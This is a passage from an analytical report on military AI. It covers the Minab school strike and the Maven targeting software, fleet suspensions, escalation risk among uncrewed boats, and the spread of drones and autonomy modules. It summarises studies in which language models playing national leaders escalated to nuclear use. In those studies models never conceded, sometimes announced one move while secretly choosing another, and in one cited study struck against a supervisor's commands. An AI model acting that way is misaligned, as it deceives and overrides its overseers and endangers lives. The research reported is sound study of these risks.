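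This is close to how a suspension should work, but it was an easy case. The aircraft was a prototype, no unit relied on it in combat, and engineers could isolate the fault. The public account comes from the manufacturer, which is trying to sell the aircraft. That account mentions no earlier warning and does not give the number of tests the corrected autopilot had to pass.

### The school at Minab, 2026

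On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the strike killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. Other counts differ slightly.

The building had once been part of a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and planners believed it still was. But it was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016, and satellite images showed a painted sports field and blue and pink walls, according to The New York Times (2026). The Defense Intelligence Agency's records still labelled it a military target.

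Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* summarises the most detailed account of the failure, a Bloomberg investigation that drew on more than two dozen current and former officials. An analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database. The site then went through Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, and became a recommended target for the first day. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir, which makes the software, replied that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting gaps in it, and that nothing showed its product had caused the strike.

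Palantir may be right about its contract, and the officials may be right that staff relied too much on the software. The staff were working from an assumption that nobody seems to have checked with the supplier. If an assumption register had included a row for the age of intelligence, they would have had a chance to discover this before the war.

Some sources blame people. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite images. But The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that, according to three CNN sources, the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to recheck old intelligence, and officials ignored them for "expediency". If so, at least one automatic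 check worked and people overrode it. That is hard to explain by too much trust in software alone, although different offices could have made different mistakes.

There were also fewer people to catch the error. Defense Secretary Hegseth had cut the staff who work on preventing civilian harm by about 90 percent, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one, according to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the school, and the rules did not require such a review.

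The military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school site, an official told the Associated Press (2026). The campaign continued, and the number of targets struck reached 13,000 after a month. There is no public sign that anyone restricted Maven in that time.

Switching Maven off might have achieved little, because planners would have kept using the same outdated database. A better restriction would have held back every fixed target whose intelligence was, say, more than a year old until somebody had looked at a recent image. A building will usually still be there the next day. Laurie Blank, a former Pentagon lawyer, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit targets planned in advance is different from responding to an attack with no time to plan. Delay can lose surprise and give the enemy time to move launchers and commanders, which is a strong reason to strike a missile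 launcher on a lorry quickly but a weak one for rushing to strike a building whose label has not changed in years.

Palantir later added a function to Maven that re-examines intelligence and flags inconsistencies. The function has found some anomalies, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. This is an improvement, but nobody has published a test of how many outdated targets it misses.

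Meanwhile, the Pentagon expanded its use of such software. In June it announced new AI tools for targeting and battle management, Bloomberg reported. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg also required every service to adopt Maven by September, according to Developments Today's *A Strike That Changed the Debate*. Officials justified this by arguing that targeting in Iran, even counting Minab, was better than it would have been without the software. They could be right, but to show it they would need to compare the rates of wrong engagements with and without Maven, and neither rate is public.

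There is also a case for responding to Minab with more automation. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could check targets against public sources such as Google Maps and send any conflicts to a person. The school was operating openly, so such a check might have found it. But if officials were already ignoring alerts, another one would help only by delaying the strike until someone dealt with it.

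The Pentagon has not released the findings of its inquiry. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked about Maven's role, and the department declined to answer publicly while the inquiry continued. By September, officials were telling Bloomberg that the inquiry had been effectively complete for months. Bloomberg later reported that Hegseth's advisers would hold the findings until after the 3 November elections, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). O'Connor found them still unreleased on 26 November, almost nine months after the strike.

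A UN investigation did publish its conclusions. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime and that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, the Article 57 duty described earlier. A White House spokeswoman responded by dismissing the UN Human Rights Council.

Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm who briefed the Defense Science Board's Patriot inquiry, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. Somebody apparently did check in Minab, but the Pentagon has not released the findings, so other commands and allied forces that use similar software may not be able to learn from them.

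### Two cases with a clear power to stop

The V-22 Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane, is not an AI system, but its grounding shows what happens when an authority can stop a whole fleet. On 29 November 2023, a gearbox broke up on an American V-22, which crashed off the Japanese island of Yakushima, killing all eight people aboard. The Air Force's investigation found that the crew had kept flying after repeated warnings of metal chips in the gearbox, and that the programme office had not adequately passed on earlier safety findings about the gears.

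Japan asked for a halt to V-22 flights the day after the crash. The US services grounded their fleets six days later, on 6 December, when early evidence pointed to a mechanical failure. The aircraft stayed on the ground for 93 days. The Navy could use the older C-2 Greyhound, which it had not yet retired, for supply flights to aircraft carriers.

Naval Air Systems Command lifted the V-22 grounding on 8 March 2024. Officials said they knew which part had failed but not yet why, so they required extra inspections, made crews practise before returning to normal missions, and at first kept flights within 30 minutes of a suitable airfield. Returning without a full explanation was defensible only if these limits made another failure survivable, and that was a gamble. In November 2024 another V-22 nearly crashed after a gearbox failure, and the services paused flights again. They then let aircraft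 with gearboxes above a set number of flying hours resume, and put tighter limits on those with newer gearboxes.

The Air Force still uses broad pauses of this kind. After an accident in May 2026, it stopped all flights of the T-38, a crewed training jet, to give investigators time to examine the evidence, according to the U.S. Air Force's *T-38 Talon operational pause* (2026).

Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. After one of its cars collided with a fire engine in August 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles told the company to halve its fleet while officials investigated. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The designers had assumed that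 pulling over was the safe response to a collision.

Even an authority with ample power to stop a system depends on others to give it the evidence. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. It found that the cars were not safe to operate in public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Officials said the company had not initially shown them the dragging, while Cruise said it had shown them the full video. The department received more footage on 13 October, 11 days before the suspension.

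Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. The department set no end date for the suspension and required the company to meet its conditions before lifting it. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, and it recalled 950 cars to change the software. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, before driverless rides had resumed in California.

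### Comparing the cases

| Case | Earlier warning | Who stopped what, and when | Terms of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Failed identification in exercises; Hawley's 1992 paper | Commanders put launchers on standby after the Tornado; the Air Force withdrew authority to fire after the F/A-18 | Air Force approval for each shot |
| Navy boats | A support boat capsized weeks before | The Defense Innovation Unit paused a software contract within weeks of the collision | Not public |
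| YFQ-42A | None reported | The company stopped flights the same day | Software change and joint review; flying again by day 45 |
| Minab | A 2019 note; reported alerts about old intelligence | No public restriction of Maven | Use continued, with new checks added later |
| V-22 | Chip warnings in flight; earlier findings about the gears | The services grounded the fleet after seven days | Extra inspections and limits on distance after 93 days |
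| Cruise | A crash in August and a halved fleet | The state suspended driverless permits after 22 days | Driverless service never resumed in California |

Five of the six cases had some earlier warning. This is weaker evidence that armed forces should act on warnings sooner than it may seem, because investigators look for warnings after an accident and usually find some. Nobody has counted the similar warnings that no accident followed. If an army had 100 analysts' notes like the one from 2019 and only one concerned a school, it would still need a way to check all 100 without stopping the campaign each time.

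The speed of each response is also hard to interpret. The quickest pause involved a prototype that no unit relied on in combat, while the system that apparently faced no restriction was in use in a war. Systems are probably stopped faster when someone has clear power to stop them and when little would be lost by stopping, but six cases are too few to separate the effects of these two factors.

In every case, people reacted to a single event or a short run of events. No system's error rate crossed a written limit, so the cases do not test whether the charts described earlier would work in the field. The decline of the Excalibur shell comes closer to such a test, because observers counted hits over several months.

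This evidence includes almost no needless suspensions. A crash that kills people leads to an inquiry and often to news reports, but when a weapon with no fault spends two weeks in a depot, the only record may be a classified log entry. Patriot is the only one of the six cases in which stopping clearly removed a defence during combat, and no missile arrived during that time, so the case does not show how much harm stopping could have caused.

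## How many deployments can raise the risk of escalation

After the Patriot shootdowns and the Cruise crash, investigators looked for faults in one system or mistakes by the people running it. Escalation can happen without either, as in the earlier example of two patrol vehicles on a border. Much of the danger comes from what the other side believes and does next. It also depends on how many systems each side has and how often those systems meet.

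Suppose two rival states, North and South, each patrol the same strait with 50 armed uncrewed boats. The boats may return fire without an operator's permission. Both governments approved them after careful tests, and neither wants a war.

### From an incident to a wider conflict

One boat's error can look like a government's decision. Suppose a northern boat mistakes a southern boat's flare for an incoming missile and fires on that boat. South's leaders see only the attack. They assume North ordered it, because wrongly assuming an accident would be dangerous, and they strike the northern boat's base. North has not yet found the software fault, so it sees an unprovoked attack on its territory and prepares a larger reply.

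*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes simulated nuclear crises between language models in which the simulation sometimes replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one, and the opponent wasn't told that this was an accident. At least one such accident happened in 86 percent of the games. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 twice chose an extreme step short of all-out nuclear war, and both times an accident turned that step into all-out war. The simulated accidents could only make moves more aggressive, so these figures don't show how often real accidents would have such results.

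Speed makes a mistake harder to stop. If each boat returns fire two seconds after an attack, and an operator needs 20 seconds to understand and cancel the exchange, the boats can trade about ten shots before the operator stops them. Neighbouring boats may receive the alert and join in. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear that AI will lead to "flash wars" of this kind.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a study by the American research institute RAND, describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. RAND calls the study exploratory, and one wargame can show that an outcome is plausible but not how likely it is. There seems to be no public record of a real clash escalating this way. North could make neighbouring boats wait 30 seconds before joining in, which would give operators time to intervene, but North would lose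 more boats if the attack was real.

Automation can also lengthen or shorten the time leaders have to decide. Suppose a missile takes ten minutes to arrive and the warning takes four minutes to reach the president. If automated processing cuts those four minutes to one, the president has nine minutes to decide instead of six. If South then buys weapons that arrive in five minutes, the president has only four minutes.

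A faster warning may also be less trustworthy. *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance* (Ariga, 2026) traces how news of a missile launch over the Korean Peninsula would pass through automated processing, data links and command networks before reaching a person. Each layer speeds up the warning but also gives an attacker another place to interfere. A president with nine minutes may need several of them to check whether the warning is genuine.

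After a boat fires, South also has to work out who or what decided to fire. It would want to respond differently depending on whether the cause was an order from North's government, a local commander's choice, a hacker or a software fault. North itself may not know for days. Players in RAND's wargame used different autonomy settings to signal resolve, but a rival may be unable to see a software setting. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

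This uncertainty can help. If North blames a malfunction, South can accept the explanation even if it has doubts, and both can back down without embarrassment. But if South accepts that excuse every time, North can attack on purpose and blame the software.

The stakes are higher when a system operates near nuclear weapons or interferes with the sensors that protect them. Suppose North sends underwater drones to look for mines, and one starts following a southern submarine that carries nuclear missiles. South may conclude that North is preparing to destroy its submarines, and so have a reason to use the missiles before losing them. North might also jam a radar to protect a conventional air raid, without realising that South relies on the same radar to detect a nuclear attack.

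Fear of such an attack can also lead a state to automate its own nuclear forces. A RAND paper (2020) describes Status-6, a Russian underwater drone meant to carry a nuclear weapon to the American coast, presumably after an American first strike. Because communicating underwater is difficult, the drone would have to get past anti-submarine defences on its own.

Finally, governments may use force more readily when they have no crew to lose. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2023), warns that armed drones may lower the political threshold for force by making it seem less risky to the state using them. North might send uncrewed boats into waters where it would never send sailors, so its boats would meet South's more often, creating more chances for an incident.

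The other side may also be more willing to shoot at a drone than at a crewed aircraft. In 2025, NATO countries typically tried to shoot down Russian drones that entered their territory, according to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. When three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace that September, NATO intercepted them but did not try to shoot them down.

### Why doubling the boats can quadruple the encounters

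Some dangers grow in proportion to the number of systems. If each boat has a one in 50 chance of straying into the other state's waters in a given month, doubling the number of boats doubles the number that stray. Possible encounters grow faster, because every northern boat can meet every southern one:

| Boats on each side | Boats expected to stray each month, both sides | Possible pairings |
|---|---|---|
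| 25 | 1 | 625 |
| 50 | 2 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 4 | 10,000 |

The number of pairings is an upper limit, because a boat can provoke only those close enough to detect it. If each side divided its 50 boats equally among five separate straits, each strait would have 100 pairings, and the total would be 500 instead of 2,500. The effect of adding boats therefore depends on where a government puts them. If each side had 50 boats in one strait and added 50 more, the number of pairings would double if the new boats all went to a second strait, but quadruple if they joined the first 50.

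The number of software versions also matters. If all the northern boats run one version and all the southern boats run another, engineers have only one combination to consider, but a bad reaction between the two could happen in any of the 2,500 pairings of boats. If North has four versions and South has five, there are 20 combinations. North can't test any of them properly because South won't share its software, so North can only test its boats against a guess at how South's will behave.

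A third state with 50 boats of its own would create three pairs of rival states and 7,500 possible pairings of opposing boats. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) tested the effect of adding participants to a conflict played out by language models. In the basic version, 65 percent of 80 games ended in war. With more actors, the share rose to 81.3 percent. The result supports the general idea that more participants make a conflict harder to control, but because the games did not involve patrol boats, it can't show how fast the danger would grow in a strait.

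### The case that uncrewed systems calm crises

The best counterargument is that shooting down a drone kills nobody, so its owner has less reason to retaliate. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested this with 28 people with military experience in seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan the American response after a fictional country shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, while the other three learned that it was crewed and that all four people aboard had died.

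All three teams that lost a crew recommended a military strike, but none of the teams that lost a drone did. One team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." The drone teams proposed measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force.

Seven games are too few for firm statistics, as Lin-Greenberg acknowledges, but chance does not explain such a clean split very well. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the teams would have ordered strikes anyway, there was only a one in 35 chance that those three would be the ones that lost a crew. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers, who on average chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

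Real events have followed a similar pattern. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

The best-known case is from June 2019, when Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone worth $130 million. President Trump planned to strike Iranian radar and missile sites, but stopped after a general estimated that the strikes would kill 150 people. DW quotes Trump as saying this was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone." The United States launched a cyberattack instead. Iran also seems to have treated crewed aircraft differently. Valley News reports that an Iranian general said Iran had chosen not to shoot at a crewed American plane nearby with about 35 people aboard.

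The case supports Lin-Greenberg's argument, but it was a close call. Trump wrote that he stopped the strike ten minutes beforehand. The Iran Primer, a reference site, quotes a senior official who said that planes were already in the air. But Trump told NBC that none had taken off and that he had not given final approval. On either account, restraint depended on the president asking how many people would die while there was still time to stop the strike.

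Better information may also calm a crisis. *The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg, 2025) argues that drones can help states gather intelligence that makes a serious conflict less likely. If South gathers boats near the border, for instance, a northern drone might show that they carry no missiles and are only practising a rescue. A state that knows others are watching may also be less tempted to plan a surprise attack. But these benefits depend on accurate information. The false report about nuclear components on a Chinese ship, described earlier, brought American forces closer to a confrontation.

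Most of this evidence concerns one remotely piloted drone at a time, and the drone in the wargames was unarmed. None of it shows how South would respond if a northern boat fired on its own and killed a southern crew. Lin-Greenberg expects that repeated losses could provoke stronger responses, and told MIT News that the effect of greater autonomy is an open question.

Uncrewed systems may also lead to more incidents. Lin-Greenberg found in another wargame that leaders may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones if they expect little retaliation, and also warns that leaders who see drones as cheap may start more confrontations. Suppose that crewed patrols in the strait have four serious incidents a year, each with a 5 percent chance of causing a wider clash. If replacing them with uncrewed boats cuts that chance to 2 percent, the strait becomes safer with fewer than ten incidents a year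 and more dangerous with more than ten. The research gives good reason to expect a lower chance per incident, but is much less informative about how many more incidents there would be.

### Crises simulated with language models

Headquarters staff may use language models to analyse a crisis or compare options, and bad advice from a model could make a conflict worse. Researchers have studied this risk by having models play national leaders or their advisers.

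Rivera and colleagues ran an early set of these simulations with invented nations in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all the models in that study escalated at first. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most models occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. The 2026 paper also reports that a 2025 study of 12 newer models had similar results, including nuclear strikes that went against a supervisor's commands.

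In Payne's longer and more detailed 2026 simulations, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers, for 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from it. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times, only once by deliberate choice. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

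GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Each deadline was the turn on which the game would end, so it put pressure on the model to avoid losing but did not shorten its time to think. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. But in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, every game ended in war once the models knew which round would be the last.

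A smaller experiment, described in League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), had a different result. AI players controlled two nuclear-armed states in a border crisis and found ways to avoid war, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and let players describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a list, so they can't say which difference from Payne's design mattered.

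*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers, but it didn't play out whole crises. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model, and chose actual use in less than 2 percent. These results are compatible with Payne's 95 percent, which counts games where either side used a nuclear weapon at any point over many turns.

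The answers were also inconsistent. When the researchers asked each escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43 percent of the questions. The average rate of nuclear threats and use was 31 percent when the models advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy.

Even the language of the prompt can affect whether a model escalates. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed state whose opponent could not retaliate. In a scenario where neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of runs in English and 17 percent in Japanese. Five other models launched in nearly every condition, whatever the language. The prompt presented the crisis as a game that the model's leaders expected it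 to win, and launching guaranteed victory, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a model would recommend a launch in other settings.

These experiments can show that a model's advice changes with the deadline, goal, country or language. Any headquarters that plans to use a model should therefore vary all four when testing it, and ask each question several times. The results apply only to the versions the researchers tested.

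Simulations cannot show how likely a real crisis is to escalate. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between models show how models behave, not how human leaders would. They suggest that models escalate partly because their training texts contain far more about threats and resolve than about backing down. Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional US-China crisis. According to Jensen and colleagues, the result shows that the models can be more aggressive than the experts.

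Games with human players are better evidence about human decisions, but Lin-Greenberg notes that players may take more risks when nothing real is at stake. No two countries have ever used nuclear weapons against each other, so researchers also have no real case to check the most extreme results against.

### Indicators a reviewer can count

Nobody can measure escalation risk directly, but a reviewer can count things that would probably change as it rises:

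| Indicator | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses | Narrowly avoided collisions; warning shots; weapons aimed at rival forces | Better reporting raises the count |
| Unexplained engagements | Attacks where nobody can establish within a day who or what decided to fire | Units may record a guess to close the case |
| Warning time | Minutes from when an alert reaches a leader to the last moment for a useful decision | An average can hide one very short case |
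| Deployments near rival forces | Days each system spends within weapon range of a rival; pairings within range | The rival may be the one that moved closer |
| Automatic replies | Share of return fire that no person approved | A high share may be necessary against missiles |
| Approaches to nuclear forces | Times a system comes near nuclear bases, submarines or warning radars | Operators may not know where these are |
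| Missions too risky for a crew | Missions that commanders approve only because nobody is aboard | Some of these, such as clearing mines, save lives |

The reviewer needs both rates and totals. Suppose that near misses in the strait rise from 4 to 12 a year, while encounters rise from 100 to 600. The rate has fallen from 4 to 2 percent, so each encounter is less likely to end in a near miss. But the number of incidents that could start a crisis has tripled, and a report that gave only the rate would hide this.

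Each record should include enough detail to show which encounters are dangerous. In 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 spy plane, killing the Chinese pilot and forcing the Americans to land in China, which held the crew. In 2023, Russian pilots forced an American MQ-9 drone to crash into the Black Sea. Both incidents involved at least one crewed aircraft, so investigators could ask about a pilot's behaviour. After a near miss between two uncrewed boats, investigators would need the software version, the autonomy setting and a log of what the operator saw.

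Clearer rules would also make near misses easier to identify. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports that existing rules for ships and aircraft either omit uncrewed vessels or require precautions they cannot take, such as posting lookouts. The article describes a tabletop exercise by two American research institutes, CNAS and the Hoover Institution, about a future South China Sea crisis in which the United States and China both use many uncrewed systems. The experts concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules even if China refuses. Tom Shugart, who convened the exercise, argued that the United States would give up little by doing so because it would probably program its vehicles to behave that way anyway.

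A reviewer could also measure how long the rival's headquarters takes to answer a call. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, letting the players communicate reduced the share of games that ended in war from 65 to 42.5 percent. If headquarters takes ten minutes to answer, a call cannot stop an exchange between boats that return fire in two seconds, but it might prevent the subsequent strike on the base.

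## How deployments spread the technology

Suppose North's boats patrol the strait for five years without a serious incident. Other governments will see that they work, and some will try to buy or build boats like them. This proliferation risk depends partly on how the technology spreads, because North can refuse to sell its boats but can't recover one that drifts ashore in a rival's territory.

### Sales, gifts and diversion

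In 2020, Turkey was arming the government in Tripoli, Libya, against Khalifa Haftar's forces, despite a UN arms embargo. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) found that Turkey had transferred the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition. The panel reported that armed drones or autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down supply convoys and retreating soldiers, and that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

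The panel did not establish that a machine had decided by itself to kill a person, although the passage became famous as the first report of this. Its main text ties no particular attack or death to the Kargu-2, and the word "or" leaves open whether ordinary armed drones did the hunting. The Kargu-2 can also fly under manual control, and the passage does not show which mode its crews used in any strike. *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (Lieber Institute, 2021) notes that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone. A news article in a casebook from the ICRC, the Red Cross organisation that promotes the laws of war, applies the panel's phrase "significant casualties" to Haftar's forces. In the panel's text, the phrase seems to refer to those forces' Pantsir air defence systems.

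The case is better evidence of how weapons spread than of autonomous killing. Turkey sent advisers and instructors along with the equipment, and the panel listed Turkish courses for artillery crews, forward observers and infantry.

Weapons can also end up elsewhere after a lawful sale. The panel identified mortar bombs held by Haftar's forces, and the manufacturer confirmed that it had supplied them to the United Arab Emirates. The panel also found that the Emirates had moved at least nine Wing Loong II armed drones from Libya to a base in Egypt. China builds these drones, but the Emirates was deciding which war to use them in.

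A large deployment can also leave behind factories that need customers. Ukraine effectively banned arms exports in 2022 to keep weapons for its own forces. By 2025 its arms industry could produce $35 billion worth of weapons a year, but domestic contracts covered only about a third of that, according to Military Times' *Blacklists, corruption and frontline needs* (2026). In spring 2026 the government adopted an export scheme called "Drone Deals". By mid-May it was signing four export contracts and pursuing about 20 more.

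### How Russia learned to build the Shahed

Russia first bought Iranian Shahed drones, which reportedly began arriving by August 2022, and then acquired the means to make them. According to Frontelligence's *Shaheds, Dollars, and Beijing*, Iran handed over drawings, software and production technology. Bermudez, Cha and Jun (2026) write in *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory* that Iran also provided advisers, training, production equipment and a first supply of components for the factory at Yelabuga.

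Factory documents obtained by the Institute for Science and International Security show a contract for 6,000 drones over two and a half years, starting in January 2023. Bermudez and colleagues report that Iran planned to deliver about 600 complete drones first. The factory would then make the airframes for the next 1,300 or so, and both airframes and major components for the remaining 4,000. By 2025 the factory was producing more than 5,500 a month, nearly as many as the contract had required in total. The cost per drone fell from about $200,000 in 2022 to about $70,000 in 2025, according to Ukrainian intelligence figures and other CNN reporting relayed by NDTV.

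Russia has since moved on to faster designs and now makes about 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4 and Geran-5 drones a month, according to *Russia builds 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4 drones a month to outrun Ukraine's interceptors* (Aris, 2026).

The original Shahed flies to preset coordinates and needs no AI, but the production line gave Russia many airframes to which it can add AI. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) reports that investigators recovered an Nvidia computer, suited to running AI, from one Shahed-136.

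Technology has also flowed back to the supplier. Bondar cites reports that Iran used Russian-made Geran-2 drones, a version of the Shahed, against the United Arab Emirates in 2026. North Korea may be learning from Russia too. Ukrainian intelligence claimed in November 2025 that Moscow planned to bring in 12,000 North Korean workers. Bermudez and colleagues say the nature of any North Korean role is unknown, but they think it more likely than not that North Korean drone engineers have at least visited the drone factory.

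### Capture and copying

Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone nearly intact in December 2011 and displayed what it called a copy in May 2014. The United States later closely copied Iran's Shahed-136 for its LUCAS attack drone, which US forces deployed to the Middle East in December 2025.

Loitering munitions give an enemy many samples because some fail to explode. This autumn, a new version of Russia's Geran-5 landed almost whole in a Ukrainian field. UA.News' *Most of the foreign components of the new Russian Gerani-5* reports that Ukrainian intelligence identified the computer and camera that help the drone navigate by comparing the ground with stored images, and found that one antenna was a Russian copy of a foreign model.

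Copying the shape of an airframe is easier than recovering protected software. According to RBC-Ukraine, the makers of one Ukrainian guidance module have locked it so that it cannot work on Russian drones if captured. Such a lock may prevent an enemy from reusing the module, but it doesn't hide what the module does or which camera and processor are enough to do it.

### Cheap autonomy modules in Ukraine

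That module, the TFL-1, comes from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. It guides a small attack drone over the last stretch of its flight, where jamming often cuts the pilot's radio link. The pilot chooses a target from up to a kilometre away, and the drone locks on and completes the attack by itself. DroneXL (2026) stresses that a person still picks every target.

The company's vision modules cost around $70 according to DroneXL, and $50 to $100 according to RBC-Ukraine. In September 2025, a complete drone with the module cost 18,500 hryvnias, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (2025). Foreign governments have also paid for similar equipment. *Ukraine to receive 33,000 AI strike kits for combat drones* (Katsimon, 2025) describes a Pentagon contract with Auterion, and *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode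 S autonomy to Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026) describes a later German-funded order.

| Product | Price | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| TFL-1 module | $50 to $100 | Tens of thousands of drones fitted with TFL modules each month by July 2026 |
| Auterion strike kit, with computer, camera and radio | About $1,500, if the contract of around $50 million covered nothing else | 33,000 due by the end of 2025 |
| Shrike drone with Auterion's Skynode S | Not public | 50,000, with deliveries starting in July 2026 |

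The Fourth Law's chief executive said that its module adds about 10 percent to a drone's cost and makes strikes two to four times as effective. If so, each successful strike costs about 45 to 70 percent less, which gives any army a strong reason to want the module. The company's figures are not test results, but use is growing. Ukraine's defence ministry says AI-guided strikes have increased tenfold this year (Defense Daily, *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*).

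The company plans to move from software that guides a drone's final approach to software that searches for targets and attacks them autonomously. If the later software runs on the same module, a software update could add target selection to drones an army already owns. A reviewer who counted only drone deliveries would miss that change.

### Parts, published models and combat data

A state can also build an autonomous weapon from commercial parts and free software. Russia's V2U drone searches for and selects its own targets. According to Bondar, it runs on an Nvidia computer mounted on a Chinese circuit board, and its software reportedly includes YOLOv5, an object-detection model that anyone can download. Versions recovered in late 2025 had no modem or other means of contacting an operator.

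Bondar examined Ukrainian records of 705 components suited to AI (processors, memory units and sensors) from recovered Russian drones. Companies headquartered in the United States made about 57 percent of the processors, 69 percent of the memory and 38 percent of the sensors. The figures do not show who sold the parts to Russia. Since 2022, many restricted parts have reached Russia through China and Hong Kong.

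Bondar finds that Russia adapts published language models, including the American Llama, the French Mistral and the Chinese Qwen and DeepSeek, for decision aids and other software. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. But the standard version of YOLOv5, a published object-detection model, was trained on everyday photographs and has no category for tanks. An army needs labelled pictures of the things it wants to attack to turn it into a useful targeting model.

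Ukraine has millions of battlefield pictures and has begun to share them. In March 2026 it opened a platform where allies and companies can train models on combat data without direct access to its other military databases, according to Military Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield AI data to allies in world-first move* (2026). Britain will initially let up to 12 companies use a dataset with more than six million recorded detections of tanks, infantry and other objects, according to *UK allows defence companies to use Ukrainian data for AI drones*.

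The platform protects the raw data better than handing over copies would, but a trained model can still give a third country much of the data's value. The sharing agreements should therefore cover the models as well as the pictures.

### The pull of a successful example

Sometimes a deployment spreads only an idea. Russia's Svod software, described earlier, followed Ukraine's success with Delta. The United States is also learning from Ukraine. In July 2026 the two governments signed a statement of intent that would let the Pentagon test Ukrainian drones, which could shape its purchases under its "Drone Dominance" initiative, according to RFE/RL's *US, Ukraine Reach Breakthrough Agreement On Drone Cooperation*.

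When two militaries adopt the same technology, it is hard to tell whether one copied the other or both were responding to the same problem. Both sides in Ukraine face jamming, so both would have reason to want drones that work without a radio link even if neither had seen the other's.

### Who adopts armed drones

Only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones before 2011. Another 18 countries obtained them between 2011 and 2019, according to *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020).

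*Droning On* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2017) found that countries facing terrorism or territorial disputes were more likely to seek drones. Democracies and autocracies were both more likely than mixed regimes to develop armed drones, and a country's technological capacity strongly predicted whether it would get the most sophisticated models. *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) found that states seeking status were also more likely to pursue armed drones. This gives some support to the idea that governments follow prestigious examples as well as military needs.

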